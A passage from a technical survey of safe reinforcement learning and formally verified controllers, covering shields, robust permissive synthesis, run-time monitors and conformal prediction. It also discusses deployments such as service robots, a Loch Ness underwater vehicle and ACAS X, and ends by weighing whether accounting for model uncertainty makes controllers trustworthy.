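| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%. These figures come from training, so they don't show how well the learners would eventually have done.

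Carr, Junges and colleagues extended shields to controllers that cannot observe the full state (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, 2022). Their shield tracks which states are possible given all past observations. It allows an action only if the controller can still avoid every hazard with certainty and reach its target with probability one. The calculation uses only the list of possible transitions, so wrong probabilities don't affect it as long as the list is right. If the task is only to avoid hazards, the list may contain transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that do.

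In their simulations, exploration was safe only with the shield, and agents trained without one sometimes still acted unsafely after training. Shielding could also speed up learning and improve final performance. When Carr and colleagues gradually switched the shield off after training, the agents kept their better performance. However, once the shield is off, the agents' safety is no longer guaranteed and is supported only by experiments.

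### Keeping the risk of a whole run below a limit

An engineer usually wants to limit the probability of an accident over a whole run, which the step-by-step rules above don't do. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always enforce such a limit without interfering with any policy that already meets it.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to start in a left or a right room. Each room has a safe route and a route that always ends in a fall, and the limit on the probability of a fall is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous route in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always falls. When the robot picks the dangerous route in one room, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the other. A shield that allows the dangerous route in both rooms therefore allows the policy that always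 falls, while a shield that blocks it in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

A safe shield must therefore fix in advance which actions it allows, for example by allowing the dangerous route only on the left. Heck and colleagues build such shields from recorded decisions. They start by allowing only the safest actions, then go through the records and add each decision if even the worst policy the shield would then allow meets the limit. The order matters because adding a useless risky decision early can leave too little of the permitted risk for a useful one later.

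The shield can also grow while the system is in service, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it would allow the dangerous route on whichever side the robot went, and the robot would always fall.

The experiments covered 36 combinations of task, agent and risk limit. A shield that limited each action's added risk separately broke the overall limit in 12 of them. The table shows four tests with agents that ignored safety. Each shield's entry gives the probability of an accident, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

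| Task | Limit | Risk without shield | Safest actions only | Limit on each action | Shield that grows between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% |
| Drone, small area | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |
| Drone, large area | 0.05 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0, 16% | 0.050, 25% |

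Limiting each action separately often blocked either nothing or almost as much as the strictest shield. The growing shield used most of the permitted risk without exceeding it and handled more than 700 decisions per second. The share of allowed actions measures how much freedom an agent keeps, but not how well it performs its task. All these guarantees assume the MDP's probabilities are known exactly.

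### Permitted actions when the model is uncertain

A permissive controller gives a set of allowed actions for each state instead of a single action. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) computes the largest such sets that still meet a specification in every model whose transition probabilities lie within the given intervals.

In a small example, a robot can take a fast action that reaches the goal with an estimated probability of 0.78, or a slower action that it must take twice. With intervals of plus or minus 0.10, the fast action guarantees a probability of at least 0.68. If the specification requires 0.65, only the fast action is permitted. If more data narrow the intervals to plus or minus 0.05, both actions meet the requirement, so the learner has more actions to choose from as the model becomes more certain.

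The program has a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state and a number for each state's guaranteed value. That value must be no higher than the worst-case average under any permitted action, and the starting state's value must be at least the required probability. An optimiser permits as many actions as these conditions allow. Because the calculation assumes the worst permitted action in every state, its bound holds for the whole run even if the learner keeps changing its choices. The proof requires that the system cannot cycle forever without reaching its target.

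The table compares these sets with ordinary robust synthesis, which keeps one action per state. It counts only states with a choice.

| Benchmark | Actions kept, single policy | Actions kept, permissive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance | 25–26% | 98–99% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 33% | 97% |
| Obstacle navigation | 24% | 67–74% |
| Warehouse | 50% | Almost 100% |

Computing time depended little on the number of states. A vehicle model with 567 states took 43 minutes with the faster of two methods, while an obstacle model with 113,000 states took three seconds. The program counts all actions equally unless engineers give them weights, so it may keep many useless actions and drop an important one. Huynh and colleagues leave tests with a learning controller for future work. Other recent papers that also connect shields with uncertain or learned models include *Robust Shielding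 for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Checking whether the model still fits

A shield computed from an uncertainty set protects the system only while the true probabilities stay in that set. A run-time monitor checks the set against the system's observed behavior. The easiest error to detect is a transition that the model rules out, since observing it once proves the model wrong. Engineers need to make this event trigger an alarm. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the guarantee ends when the environment contradicts the model, and the shield then permits every action.

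Wrong probabilities take longer to detect. Suppose the uncertainty set puts the chance of a fall on each climb between 0.04 and 0.06. A monitor can keep a score that starts at 1, doubles after each fall and is multiplied by 0.936 after each climb without a fall. If the chance of a fall is 0.06, the expected factor is 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.936, just under 1, and it is smaller for lower chances. The score is then a supermartingale, like the certificates in the previous section, so it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20 however long the monitor runs. Engineers can therefore check it after every climb and raise an alarm at 20.

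If the true chance of a fall has doubled to 0.12, this alarm typically takes more than 100 climbs to sound, and the robot falls about 15 times first. Monitoring frequent, harmless events that share a cause with the dangerous ones is better. In the model, the chance of rolling back down the ramp is 0.50. If a worn surface raises it to 0.70, a similar score that is multiplied by 1.4 after each climb with a roll back and by 0.6 after each climb without one reaches 20 after about 40 climbs. Engineers who run several monitors have to divide the permitted rate of false alarms among them.

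If the monitor raises no alarm, the model may still be wrong, because the monitor may have too little data. The monitor also tests the model only on the actions the system takes.

When an alarm sounds, the system needs a fallback whose safety doesn't depend on the assumption that failed. The robot can return to the corridor, or stop and call a person. A drone over water can't stop, so its shield should always keep a landing site within reach.

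The engineers can then repair the model. If they widen the interval for a fall to between 0.04 and 0.12, the ramp's guaranteed probability of success drops from 0.88 to 0.76, and a robust controller avoids it. They can also relearn the intervals from recent data, as in the anytime learning described earlier. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, describe a method by Pranger and others that regularly updates the transition probabilities from observed behaviour and computes a new shield. Their own method doesn't even require knowing which transitions are possible. But a shield learned only from data cannot block the actions that lead to a hazard until the data contain some sign of that hazard.

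### Bounding prediction errors without a model

Engineers may not have a model they trust for some parts of the environment, such as how people walk along a corridor. A robot can instead use a program that predicts where people will be, and stay clear of the predicted positions. Conformal prediction gives a safety margin for the program's errors without assuming anything about how the program works or how the errors are distributed.

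The engineers record the largest prediction error in each of 99 calibration runs. They sort these errors and take the 95th smallest, say 0.4 m. The largest error in a new run is then at most 0.4 m with probability at least 0.95. The engineers use only one error per run because errors at successive moments of the same run tend to be similar and don't count as separate evidence.

The argument requires the 100 runs, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. As with the sampled environments earlier, the new run's error is then equally likely to have any rank, so with probability 0.95 it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. With *n* calibration runs and a permitted failure rate of α, the engineers use the error with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A poor prediction program widens the margin but doesn't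 invalidate it.

The 0.95 is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. About one team in forty would get a margin that covers fewer than 90% of new runs. If the calibration runs are independent, a team that wants to be 95% confident of covering at least 95% of new runs can use the 98th smallest error instead.

### When the controller changes the data

A controller's own actions can break exchangeability. The robot made its calibration runs without the extra 0.4 m. Once it keeps further away, people may step into the gap and move in ways the program predicts less well. A learning controller makes the problem worse, since each update can bring the robot into situations unlike those in which the old errors were measured.

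The most direct repair is to keep the controller and its margin fixed and test them on fresh runs. If the error exceeds the margin in at most one of 99 independent runs, the engineers can be 95% confident that it exceeds the margin in no more than 5% of runs. They need to repeat the test after every change to the controller. If they want 95% confidence that all the conclusions are correct, they also need to divide the 5% chance of a wrong conclusion among the tests.

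If the change is small, the engineers can allow for it instead. Suppose they can show that the update changes the probability of any event in a run by at most 0.03. The 95th smallest error then still covers a new run with probability at least 0.92, and the 98th smallest with probability at least 0.95. Justifying the 0.03 is difficult because it requires some knowledge of how people react to the robot.

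Weighting the old runs can also correct for a change of policy, if both controllers choose their actions at random with known probabilities. Runs that the new controller would produce more often get more weight. The unknown behaviour of the people cancels out of the weights, provided they react the same way to the same actions. But the weights quickly become extreme. If each of 50 actions in a run is 10% more likely under the new controller, that run's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so a few runs can dominate the result. The method also can't assess actions the old controller never took.

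Another repair adjusts the margin continually and doesn't need exchangeability. For example, the robot might widen its margin by 19 cm after each run in which the error exceeded it, and narrow it by 1 cm after every other run. If the error exceeds the margin in *M* of *T* runs, the margin changes by 19*M* − (*T* − *M*) = 20*M* − *T* centimetres. If the margin ends no more than 100 cm above its starting value after 1,000 runs, then *M* is at most 55, or 5.5% of the runs. This bound holds even if people change their behaviour or the controller keeps learning. But it guarantees nothing about any single run, and failures may cluster just after a change, before the margin has grown enough.

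## Verified controllers in robots, aircraft and maintenance

The delivery robot in the earlier sections is invented, but similar robots have worked for months in offices and care homes. Deployments can show whether a model fits the building, which no proof can. They test a particular guarantee only if someone compares the promised probability with the observed outcomes, and few of the projects below did so.

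### Robots in offices and care homes

*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports four deployments of wheeled robots, two doing security work with the company G4S and two in a care home in Vienna. The robots checked whether fire exits had been left open, guided visitors and offered information on a touch screen.

The engineers placed points on a map by hand, for instance on either side of a door, and linked them with edges. Each action in the resulting MDP was an attempt to travel along an edge, with a probability of success and an expected duration. The robot logged every attempt, and a program searched the logs for regular patterns over time, so both estimates for a corridor could vary by hour. Solving the MDP gave a policy that favoured quick, reliable edges and avoided places where the robot had got stuck.

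*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) generates policies that are guaranteed to maximise the probability of finishing the task. Among policies that do this equally well, it picks those that complete as much of the task as possible if part of it turns out to be impossible, and then minimises the expected time. In a simulated example, a robot has to visit three rooms, each with a door that is open with probability 0.9, and must never block a fire exit. The direct route has a 0.2 chance of leaving the robot at the exit, so the policy takes a detour. It completes the task with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. Taking the direct route once would reduce this to about 0.58.

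These probabilities are single estimates, and the guarantee covers only a model with exactly those values. If each door were open with probability 0.8, the same policy would succeed with probability only 0.51.

The method was fast enough for daily use. At an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, a robot carried objects between people across more than 2,000 square metres, on a map with 94 points and four doors that a person had to hold open. If the receiver didn't take the object, the robot returned it to the sender. The model had 10,976 states, and 16,672 when combined with the task, and the robot's software built and solved it in under seven seconds.

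Hawes and colleagues measured how long the robots kept going without help from an expert, and how much of their permitted working time they spent on tasks:

| Deployment | Distance | Tasks completed | Longest run | Time spent on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 27.9 km | 1,985 | 7 days | 39% |
| Security, 2014 | 20.6 km | 963 | 7 days | 18% |
| Care home, 2015 | 23.4 km | 865 | 15 days | 54% |
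| Security, 2015 | 44.3 km | 4,631 | 28 days | 51% |

The robots ran for 104 days in all, but much of their endurance came from software that restarted crashed components and tried to recover from navigation failures. In 2015 the robots made 2,288 recovery attempts, of which 900 worked, meaning that no new failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel. When a robot was stuck on carpet, only 16 of 263 attempts worked. When a robot's bumper was pressed, it usually asked a passer-by for a push.

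Of the seven runs in 2015, one ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two ended because of bugs in the project's own software, and four ended because of faults in other hardware or software. The 28-day run ended because the motors stopped responding to commands. A model of the probability that a robot gets through a door covers none of these events, so better estimates of those probabilities would not have prevented them.

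The deployments therefore show that a robot can plan with a learned MDP for weeks in a building full of people. Hawes and colleagues report no comparison with hand-designed routes, so the deployments don't show how much the MDP helped. The two measures also don't show whether tasks succeeded as often as the policies guaranteed.

### An underwater vehicle in Loch Ness

One such comparison involves a small underwater vehicle that collects data from sensors on the bed of a lake or sea. Radio doesn't work at that depth, and sound carries only a few hundred bits per second over a couple of kilometres, so the vehicle has to come close to each sensor. Without outside help, its estimate of its position drifts by 10% to 30% of the distance it travels.

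In *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks*, Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues (2022) defined each underwater location by the sensors the vehicle can receive signals from there, which avoided a model with hidden positions. A dive towards one location may end at another, or leave the vehicle lost and force it to surface for a satellite fix. They estimated the probability of each outcome by counting how often it occurred in many runs of a navigation simulator. The amount of data each sensor holds is also unknown until the vehicle comes within range.

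PRISM computed the policy in advance. The vehicle carried it as a table of about one gigabyte and only had to look up its next action. The policy maximises the expected value of the data retrieved in 75 minutes, with each byte about an event, such as a passing animal, worth five bytes of routine measurements. The policy has no worst-case bound, and it was computed as if the simulator's frequencies were exact.

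The hand-designed alternative followed the shortest tour of the five sensors and aimed to spend equal time at each. The table gives the value of the data each method retrieved from the same starting contents.

| Test | Synthesised policy | Hand-designed tour |
|---|---|---|
| Loch Ness, one run each | 8,860 | 5,256 |
| Simulation, mean of 20 runs | 7,939 | 5,527 |
| Simulation, standard deviation | 800 | 1,454 |

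In the loch, the vehicle running the policy skipped the most distant sensor and spent the time on nearer ones. The policy collected 69% more than the tour did in the field and 44% more in simulation. A single field run of each would be little evidence on its own, but both results were close to their simulated means. That agreement is weaker evidence because Budd and colleagues tuned the simulators to match conditions during the trials.

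The result supports planning with probabilities. Unlike the fixed tour, the policy can react when a sensor turns out to be nearly empty. In further simulations, the policy's lead over the tour grew as the vehicle received position fixes less often. But a hand-written rule that also reacted to the sensors' reports might have closed part of the gap, and the trial didn't test a guarantee. Parker presents both this vehicle and the service robots as examples of control based on probabilistic model checking.

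### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, say it has substantially reduced the risk of mid-air collisions, but that its logic is hard to modify and to adapt to new sensors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore developed a successor, ACAS X, whose logic comes from an optimisation instead of hand-written rules.

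The optimisation treats an encounter as an MDP. Its state includes the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the current advisory. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. Each outcome has a penalty, which is very high for a near-collision and much lower for an alert or a change of advisory. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the expected penalty of every action in every state, and stores the results in a table.

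In an example with invented numbers, a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 5. With 40 seconds to go, the chance of a near-collision is 0.0004 without an alert and 0.0001 with one. The expected penalty is 4 without an alert and 6 with one, so the system stays silent. Ten seconds later, the chances have risen to 0.002 and 0.0003. The expected penalties are now 20 and 8, so the system alerts the pilot. Raising the penalty for an alert would reduce needless alarms but slightly increase the risk.

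In flight, the collision avoidance system estimates the position and speed of nearby aircraft from its sensors, weighs the costs of the possible actions and picks one, according to MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that noisy sensors and the variability of pilots and aircraft make such a system hard to build.

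Early versions of the optimisation used a model in which every pilot responds to every alert in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that the system can become less safe when pilots depart from this model in flight, and they replace it with one that assigns probabilities to different responses.

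### A proof in a different model

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) built a second model of the same encounter rather than trying to verify the MDP. This model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions such as a new advisory. It has no probabilities, so a theorem about it covers every motion that its assumptions allow, however unlikely.

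In this model, the other aircraft, called the "intruder", flies at constant velocity, and a collision means that it comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) list the assumptions for each advisory. For "do not climb", for example, they assume that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity.

An example shows how these assumptions determine which advice is safe. Two aircraft approach head-on in level flight at the same altitude, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot's aircraft stays level for five seconds. It then takes 3.1 seconds to reach the required climb rate, gaining 39 feet, and another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 feet of the required 100-foot vertical separation. The advisory is therefore safe only if at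 least 10.6 seconds remain before the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally. At a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, the two aircraft must be at least 11,100 feet apart when the advisory appears.

If the pilot takes eight seconds to react, the required time rises to 13.6 seconds. If the pilot reacts on time but the intruder is climbing at 10 feet per second, it rises to 17.6 seconds.

The proof generalises this calculation. Let *L* be a formula that is true when following the advisory avoids a collision for ever, without any further advice. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the main theorem in roughly this form:

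$$(\mathit{init}\wedge L)\ \rightarrow\ \big[\big(((\mathit{advisory};\,?L)\cup \mathit{skip});\ \mathit{acc};\ \mathit{motion}\big)^{*}\big]\ \mathit{nocol}$$

The part in square brackets is a loop. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test *L*, or leaves the old one in force. The pilot then sets the acceleration and the aircraft move. By the theorem, if the encounter starts in a safe configuration, the aircraft do not collide, however many rounds the loop runs.

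By the theorem, a system is safe if all its advisories pass the test, but this doesn't show that the advisories in the ACAS X table pass. A program can check them by evaluating *L*. The original definition of *L* refers to all future times, which is convenient for a proof but awkward to compute, so Jeannin and colleagues also derived an explicit formula that doesn't refer to all future times and proved that it serves the same purpose.

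Comparing the safe regions with a version of ACAS X then in development revealed advisories that conflicted with the theorem. In those configurations, a pilot could follow the advice exactly as the model assumed and still come too close to the intruder.

Some conflicts are less serious than they appear, because ACAS X can begin with mild advice and strengthen it later, which the first version of *L* doesn't allow for. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* therefore also covers subsequent advisories, so an advisory can be acceptable if a later one could still prevent the collision. If an advisory fails even this weaker test, no later advisory in the model could prevent the collision.

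### Optimising in one model and checking in another

An optimiser that minimises average cost may accept a small chance of a near-collision to avoid many needless alerts. A worst-case test treats the same decision as a failure, so the two models can disagree even if the optimiser worked perfectly. They can also disagree because the table's grid is too coarse or because its designers chose a cost badly, which are errors the designers would want to fix. The proof doesn't show which of these causes is responsible, but it narrows the problem to a list of configurations that an engineer can examine.

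Checking the table against its own MDP would have been less informative, because it could reveal a programming error but not a cost or probability that was wrong from the start. The hybrid model can reveal some of these errors because different people built it from different assumptions. It isn't fully independent, though, because the FAA's TCAS office sponsored the verification. Comparing the models also can't expose a wrong assumption that they share. For instance, if both assume that pilots respond within five seconds, neither shows what happens when a pilot takes eight.

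The most questionable of these assumptions is that the intruder flies at constant velocity, because its pilot may turn or climb. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes this assumption by modeling the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions and may make matters worse, perhaps out of confusion. This is the same step as giving nature a choice in a robust MDP. The paper's safe regions keep quantities such as the pilot's acceleration as symbols, so when ACAS X changes, engineers can insert new values without a new proof.

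The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that derives the explicit safe region from the trajectory automatically. Automation matters because a proof about one version of the table soon goes out of date if the table keeps changing.

ACAS X is now a family of systems. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists versions for airliners, large and small unmanned aircraft, and helicopters, and reports billions of simulated flight hours with far fewer needless alerts. RTCA, which writes US avionics standards, published one for the airliner version in 2018 and one for large unmanned aircraft in 2020. These standards define how the equipment must perform but don't require airlines to install it. The conflicts Jeannin and colleagues found were in an earlier version and may not exist in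 the standardised ones. Their guarantee has been tested only against the table, in a model.

### Maintaining parts of unknown quality

PrimaVera, a Dutch research project, works on predictive maintenance, which schedules repairs based on the condition of each part instead of at fixed intervals. The uncertainty in maintenance comes from the equipment, because two parts of the same type can wear at very different rates and the operator often doesn't know whether the installed part wears quickly or slowly.

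An MDP for this problem has states such as "good", "worn" and "failed", and actions such as "continue", "inspect" and "replace". The following figures illustrate the difficulty and don't come from the project. A worn pump has to last six months until the next service, and the operator accepts at most a 0.20 chance of failure. In the pooled records of all pumps, worn pumps fail with probability 0.03 per month. The chance of failure within six months is then 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 0.17, so the nominal policy leaves the pump in place.

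Now suppose one pump in eight comes from a weak batch that fails with probability 0.10 per month, and the others fail with probability 0.02. The average is still 0.03, but a weak pump has a 0.47 chance of failing before the service. A robust policy computed for the range from 0.02 to 0.10 replaces every worn pump. This is safe but wasteful, since seven out of eight would have met the limit without replacement, with a 0.11 chance of failure.

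If a vibration test can identify the weak pumps, the better policy is to test first and replace only those. To justify this policy, the engineers need a model in which each pump's quality stays the same from month to month, such as a multiple-environment MDP, rather than a model with separate intervals for each month.

Maintenance also limits what operators can learn about failures. Like the robot that never tries the ramp, an operator who replaces every worn pump never learns how long worn pumps last. The operator can leave some worn pumps running where a failure would do little harm, such as beside a working spare. The guarantee for this example holds only in the model, and testing it would require records of failures that good maintenance is meant to prevent.

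### From the model to the field

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) surveys the obstacles to using these methods on real robots. It doesn't rank them by frequency, but the same assumptions keep causing trouble: that the robot knows its own state, that disturbances stay within known limits, that the model describes physical contact correctly, and that the surroundings don't change. The service robots had trouble with the last two in particular, because of the carpet and the people in the corridors.

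Limits on disturbances are hard to choose. If designers overestimate the current around an underwater vehicle, they may find no feasible plan, and if they underestimate it, they may lose the vehicle. In work that the survey describes, Verhagen and others instead use a program that looks for the strongest disturbance under which some controller can still meet the specification, and returns both the disturbance and the controller. If the program returns a current of 0.3 metres per second, the crew can compare this with the day's conditions and decide whether to launch. The crew must still judge the real current, but they do so later, when they know more.

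Control is harder still when robots must make contact with objects. In another study by Tumova and colleagues, robots had to move a free-floating object to a series of places by bumping into it, as they might on a space station. The planner used a simple model of each impact and allowed for an error in the resulting speed. On a laboratory platform that imitates weightlessness in two dimensions, the plan alone wasn't enough, so the robots had to replan and correct their movements as they went. The researchers attribute this to approximations in the model and disturbances that the plan had left out.

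None of the field deployments in this section tested a robust guarantee. The service robots and the Loch Ness vehicle used single estimates. The drone benchmarks and the spacecraft study allowed for an uncertain model but were run only on computers.

Such a test can be small. The engineers would compute a worst-case probability, keep the policy fixed, and count successes in the field. Twenty-nine independent missions without a failure would support a guarantee of 0.90 with 95% confidence, which is about 36 hours under way for the vehicle in Loch Ness. A guarantee of 0.99 would require 299 such missions. The service robots completed 4,631 tasks in a single deployment, so a project of that size could also check whether tasks with a predicted success rate of 0.9 succeed nine times in ten.

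Passing the test wouldn't prove that the uncertainty set was right, since a cautious policy can succeed even when the true model lies outside the set, as it did for the simulated drones. A clear failure would be more informative, because it would show that the set or another assumption in the proof was wrong.

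## Why accounting for uncertainty is argued to make controllers trustworthy

People can trust a controller that doesn't deserve it. If a delivery robot in an office runs for a month without a fall, the staff will probably trust it, but it may have stayed upright only because the floor was dry. Whether it deserves their trust depends on how it would behave on a wet floor and how good the evidence about that is.

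Writing on verification often fails to distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, discusses formal methods under the heading "Verify, to Trust" and describes proofs as a way to increase people's trust that a system will behave as desired. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 article in *Communications of the ACM*, has a subtitle about making AI "more trustworthy". But a proof based on a wrong model can increase people's trust without making the system any safer. The question is therefore whether people have better reason to rely on a controller whose designers allowed for errors in the model than on one whose designers treated the model as exact.

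### The argument

The argument that accounting for uncertainty makes controllers trustworthy starts from the premise that no model of an environment is exact. Badings made this point about transition probabilities in his interview with Junges. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, extends it to formal methods in general, whose guarantees are only as good as the model.

A guarantee that ignores uncertainty in the model can be false without the proof showing it. The proof that the ramp succeeds with probability 0.92 would look the same if the true probability were 0.88. Jansen traces the danger to statistical errors in limited data, and Parker and Badings warn that optimal policies are sensitive to these errors.

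The proposed remedy is to represent uncertainty explicitly in the model. Jansen argues that decisions must be verifiably robust against uncertainty where safety requirements are strict. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had made a similar argument in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), writing that when engineers learn a model from data, verification and control should treat the uncertainty in its parameters as a "first-class entity". One formalism they recommend is the convex MDP, a robust MDP with convex uncertainty sets.

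In effect, an ordinary guarantee covers a set with one member, and a guarantee over a larger set survives more errors.

Once the set is on paper, other people can examine it. Wing writes the verification task as

$$E, M \models P$$

which means that system *M* has property *P* in environment *E*. Engineers include *E* to make their assumptions explicit. For a machine-learned component she proposes writing *D*, *M* ⊨ *P* instead, where *D* describes the data, including data the component has not yet met. Somebody who doubts that the robot falls on at most 6% of its climbs can go and count.

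Besides a written list of assumptions, Seshia and colleagues want the system to be able to monitor its assumptions efficiently while it runs. If there is a human operator, they also want the assumptions to translate into an explanation that the operator understands. Meeting either goal can require stronger assumptions than safety does, so the guarantee covers fewer situations. For example, the weakest assumption under which a drone is safe might be a complicated condition on the order and strength of gusts over the next minute. Requiring wind below 8 metres per second at the launch site would ground the drone on some days when it could have flown safely, but an operator can check the wind speed with one instrument. Seshia and colleagues accept that engineers may have to settle for the stronger assumption.

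The operator can then base their reliance on the guarantee on the evidence behind it. If the engineers computed the set from summer flights, the operator has reason to rely on the guarantee in July and much less reason in January. With a single estimate, the operator has no range to compare with the day's conditions.

This argument is about whether to trust the claim made about a controller, and it gives little information about how well the controller performs. If the best estimates for the delivery robot happen to be right, the robust policy does slightly worse than the one that ignored uncertainty. The argument also supports checking a controller against a set of possible models, however the engineers obtained that controller. If someone computed the ramp policy from single estimates and then evaluated it over the whole set, the guarantee of 0.88 would be just as valid as if a robust algorithm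 had found the policy. Designing for the worst case helps because it searches for a policy that will pass this check.

### Errors outside the set

An engineer who writes "between 0.04 and 0.06" instead of one exact number may still have both bounds wrong. The records may be unrepresentative, the wheels may wear, or the robot may meet something that isn't in the model. A guarantee over a set can then also be false without warning.

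Wing raises the same problem for her *D*. Engineers are likely to make the same assumptions about unseen data that they used to build the component, so a check based on those assumptions seems circular. She suggests testing the description of the data by separate means, such as the tools statisticians use to criticise their own models. Another option she gives is to start with a description small enough to check by hand and revise it as verification turns up problems.

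A further reply is that a guarantee often weakens only slightly when the real system is just outside the set of models. Suppose the true probabilities at each step can be obtained from those of one model in the set by moving a total probability of at most ε. The real system then departs from that model with probability at most ε at each step, and at most *T*ε over *T* steps, so the guaranteed probability of success can be too high by at most *T*ε. For a task of 20 steps with an ε of 0.002, a guarantee of 0.90 means that the true probability of success is at least 0.86.

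The bound is not useful when the error is large, as it may be when the engineers have left out a transition. It is also not useful for tasks without a time limit, such as the earlier example of waiting for a door to open.

Engineers can also ask how much uncertainty can be added to an MDP before a property fails, which Badings and colleagues list among the field's open problems. For the ramp, the answer is easy to compute. If rolling back keeps its probability of 0.50 and a fall has probability *f*, the robot eventually reaches the dock with probability 1 − 2*f*, so a specification of 0.85 holds as long as *f* is at most 0.075. An inspector may find it easier to judge whether 0.075 is comfortably above anything in the records than whether the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 is right. A run-time monitor can then watch for signs that the probability of a fall has drifted towards 0.075.

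### Sets too wide to use

The obvious way to guard against a wrong uncertainty set is to widen it. Seshia and colleagues show the problem with this using a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to define all the variables in the environment. If engineers let everything uncertain behave in any way at all, the verifier reports so many failures that could never happen on a road that its output becomes useless.

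In synthesis, the same excess produces a guarantee close to zero, or a controller that never moves the robot. Rectangularity can add to the excess by combining worst cases that cannot occur together. With Hoeffding's inequality, fifty climbs could support a guarantee of only 0.48 for the ramp, which may well be true but is too low to justify sending a robot up it.

In Radboud University's *This AI-model is more certain about uncertainty*, Badings warns against expecting one model to take a drone through every area in the world, and recommends starting with the most likely environments. Narrowing the claim this way makes the guarantee usable, but the operator must then keep the drone inside those environments. The guarantee also doesn't cover the unlikely environments, where some accidents will happen.

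A weak guarantee has one use, since engineers can find out why it is weak. If more climbs would narrow the intervals, they should collect more data. But if the intervals are wide because the ramp's behaviour varies with the weather, more data won't help, and they should roughen the surface instead.

### What the specification leaves out

Robust methods account for uncertainty about the environment but treat the specification as exact. The delivery robot's specification mentions only the dock and the hazard, so a policy that meets it may also knock into people's ankles or block the lift. If knocking into ankles reduces the chance of a fall by a fraction of a percent, the optimiser will choose it, because the specification doesn't penalise it.

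Seshia and colleagues say that good specifications are hard to write even in areas where formal verification has succeeded, and that learned components make it harder. For example, it is hard to write a specification for a camera module that has to tell people from other objects. They propose specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the module, for example by requiring that it keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This requirement is easy to state and makes no reference to machine learning.

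The proposal works best when the harm is physical and measurable. Wing points out that some properties people want from AI, such as transparency, have no formal definition yet and may never have one, so verification will cover only what somebody can formalise. Even what counts as robust depends on the task. In her example, a program that recognises cars on the road should ignore a dent in the door, but one used for quality control in a factory should detect it.

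The numbers in a specification are also choices. A required probability of 0.9 allows one run in ten to end in a fall down the stairwell, and the people who use the stairs might have chosen a different number. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme on mathematical assurance for AI, lists among the programme's unsolved problems how the people affected by a system should help set the acceptable risk and how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

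The usual reply to these objections is that people can at least criticize a written specification, since anyone can read the robot's formula and notice that it omits the ankles. In practice, people are more likely to notice the omission by watching the robot, which is also a reason to run trials in the building.

### Proofs, confidence and the machine that gets built

People may read more into words like "provably" than the proof establishes. Radboud University's article says the method gives an exact answer to how probable it is that a drone will hit an obstacle. The answer is exact for the drone in the model. A few lines later, Badings adds that nobody can eliminate the uncertainty completely and that meaningful results still need assumptions, but a busy reader may remember only the word "exact".

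The best protection is to publish the figure and its conditions together. For the long route in the earlier example, "succeeds with probability at least 0.84" is a poor summary unless it also gives the 95% confidence level, the 2,000 trips that supplied the data, and the days and floors on which the robot made them. The proof doesn't establish whether operators will keep these conditions in mind.

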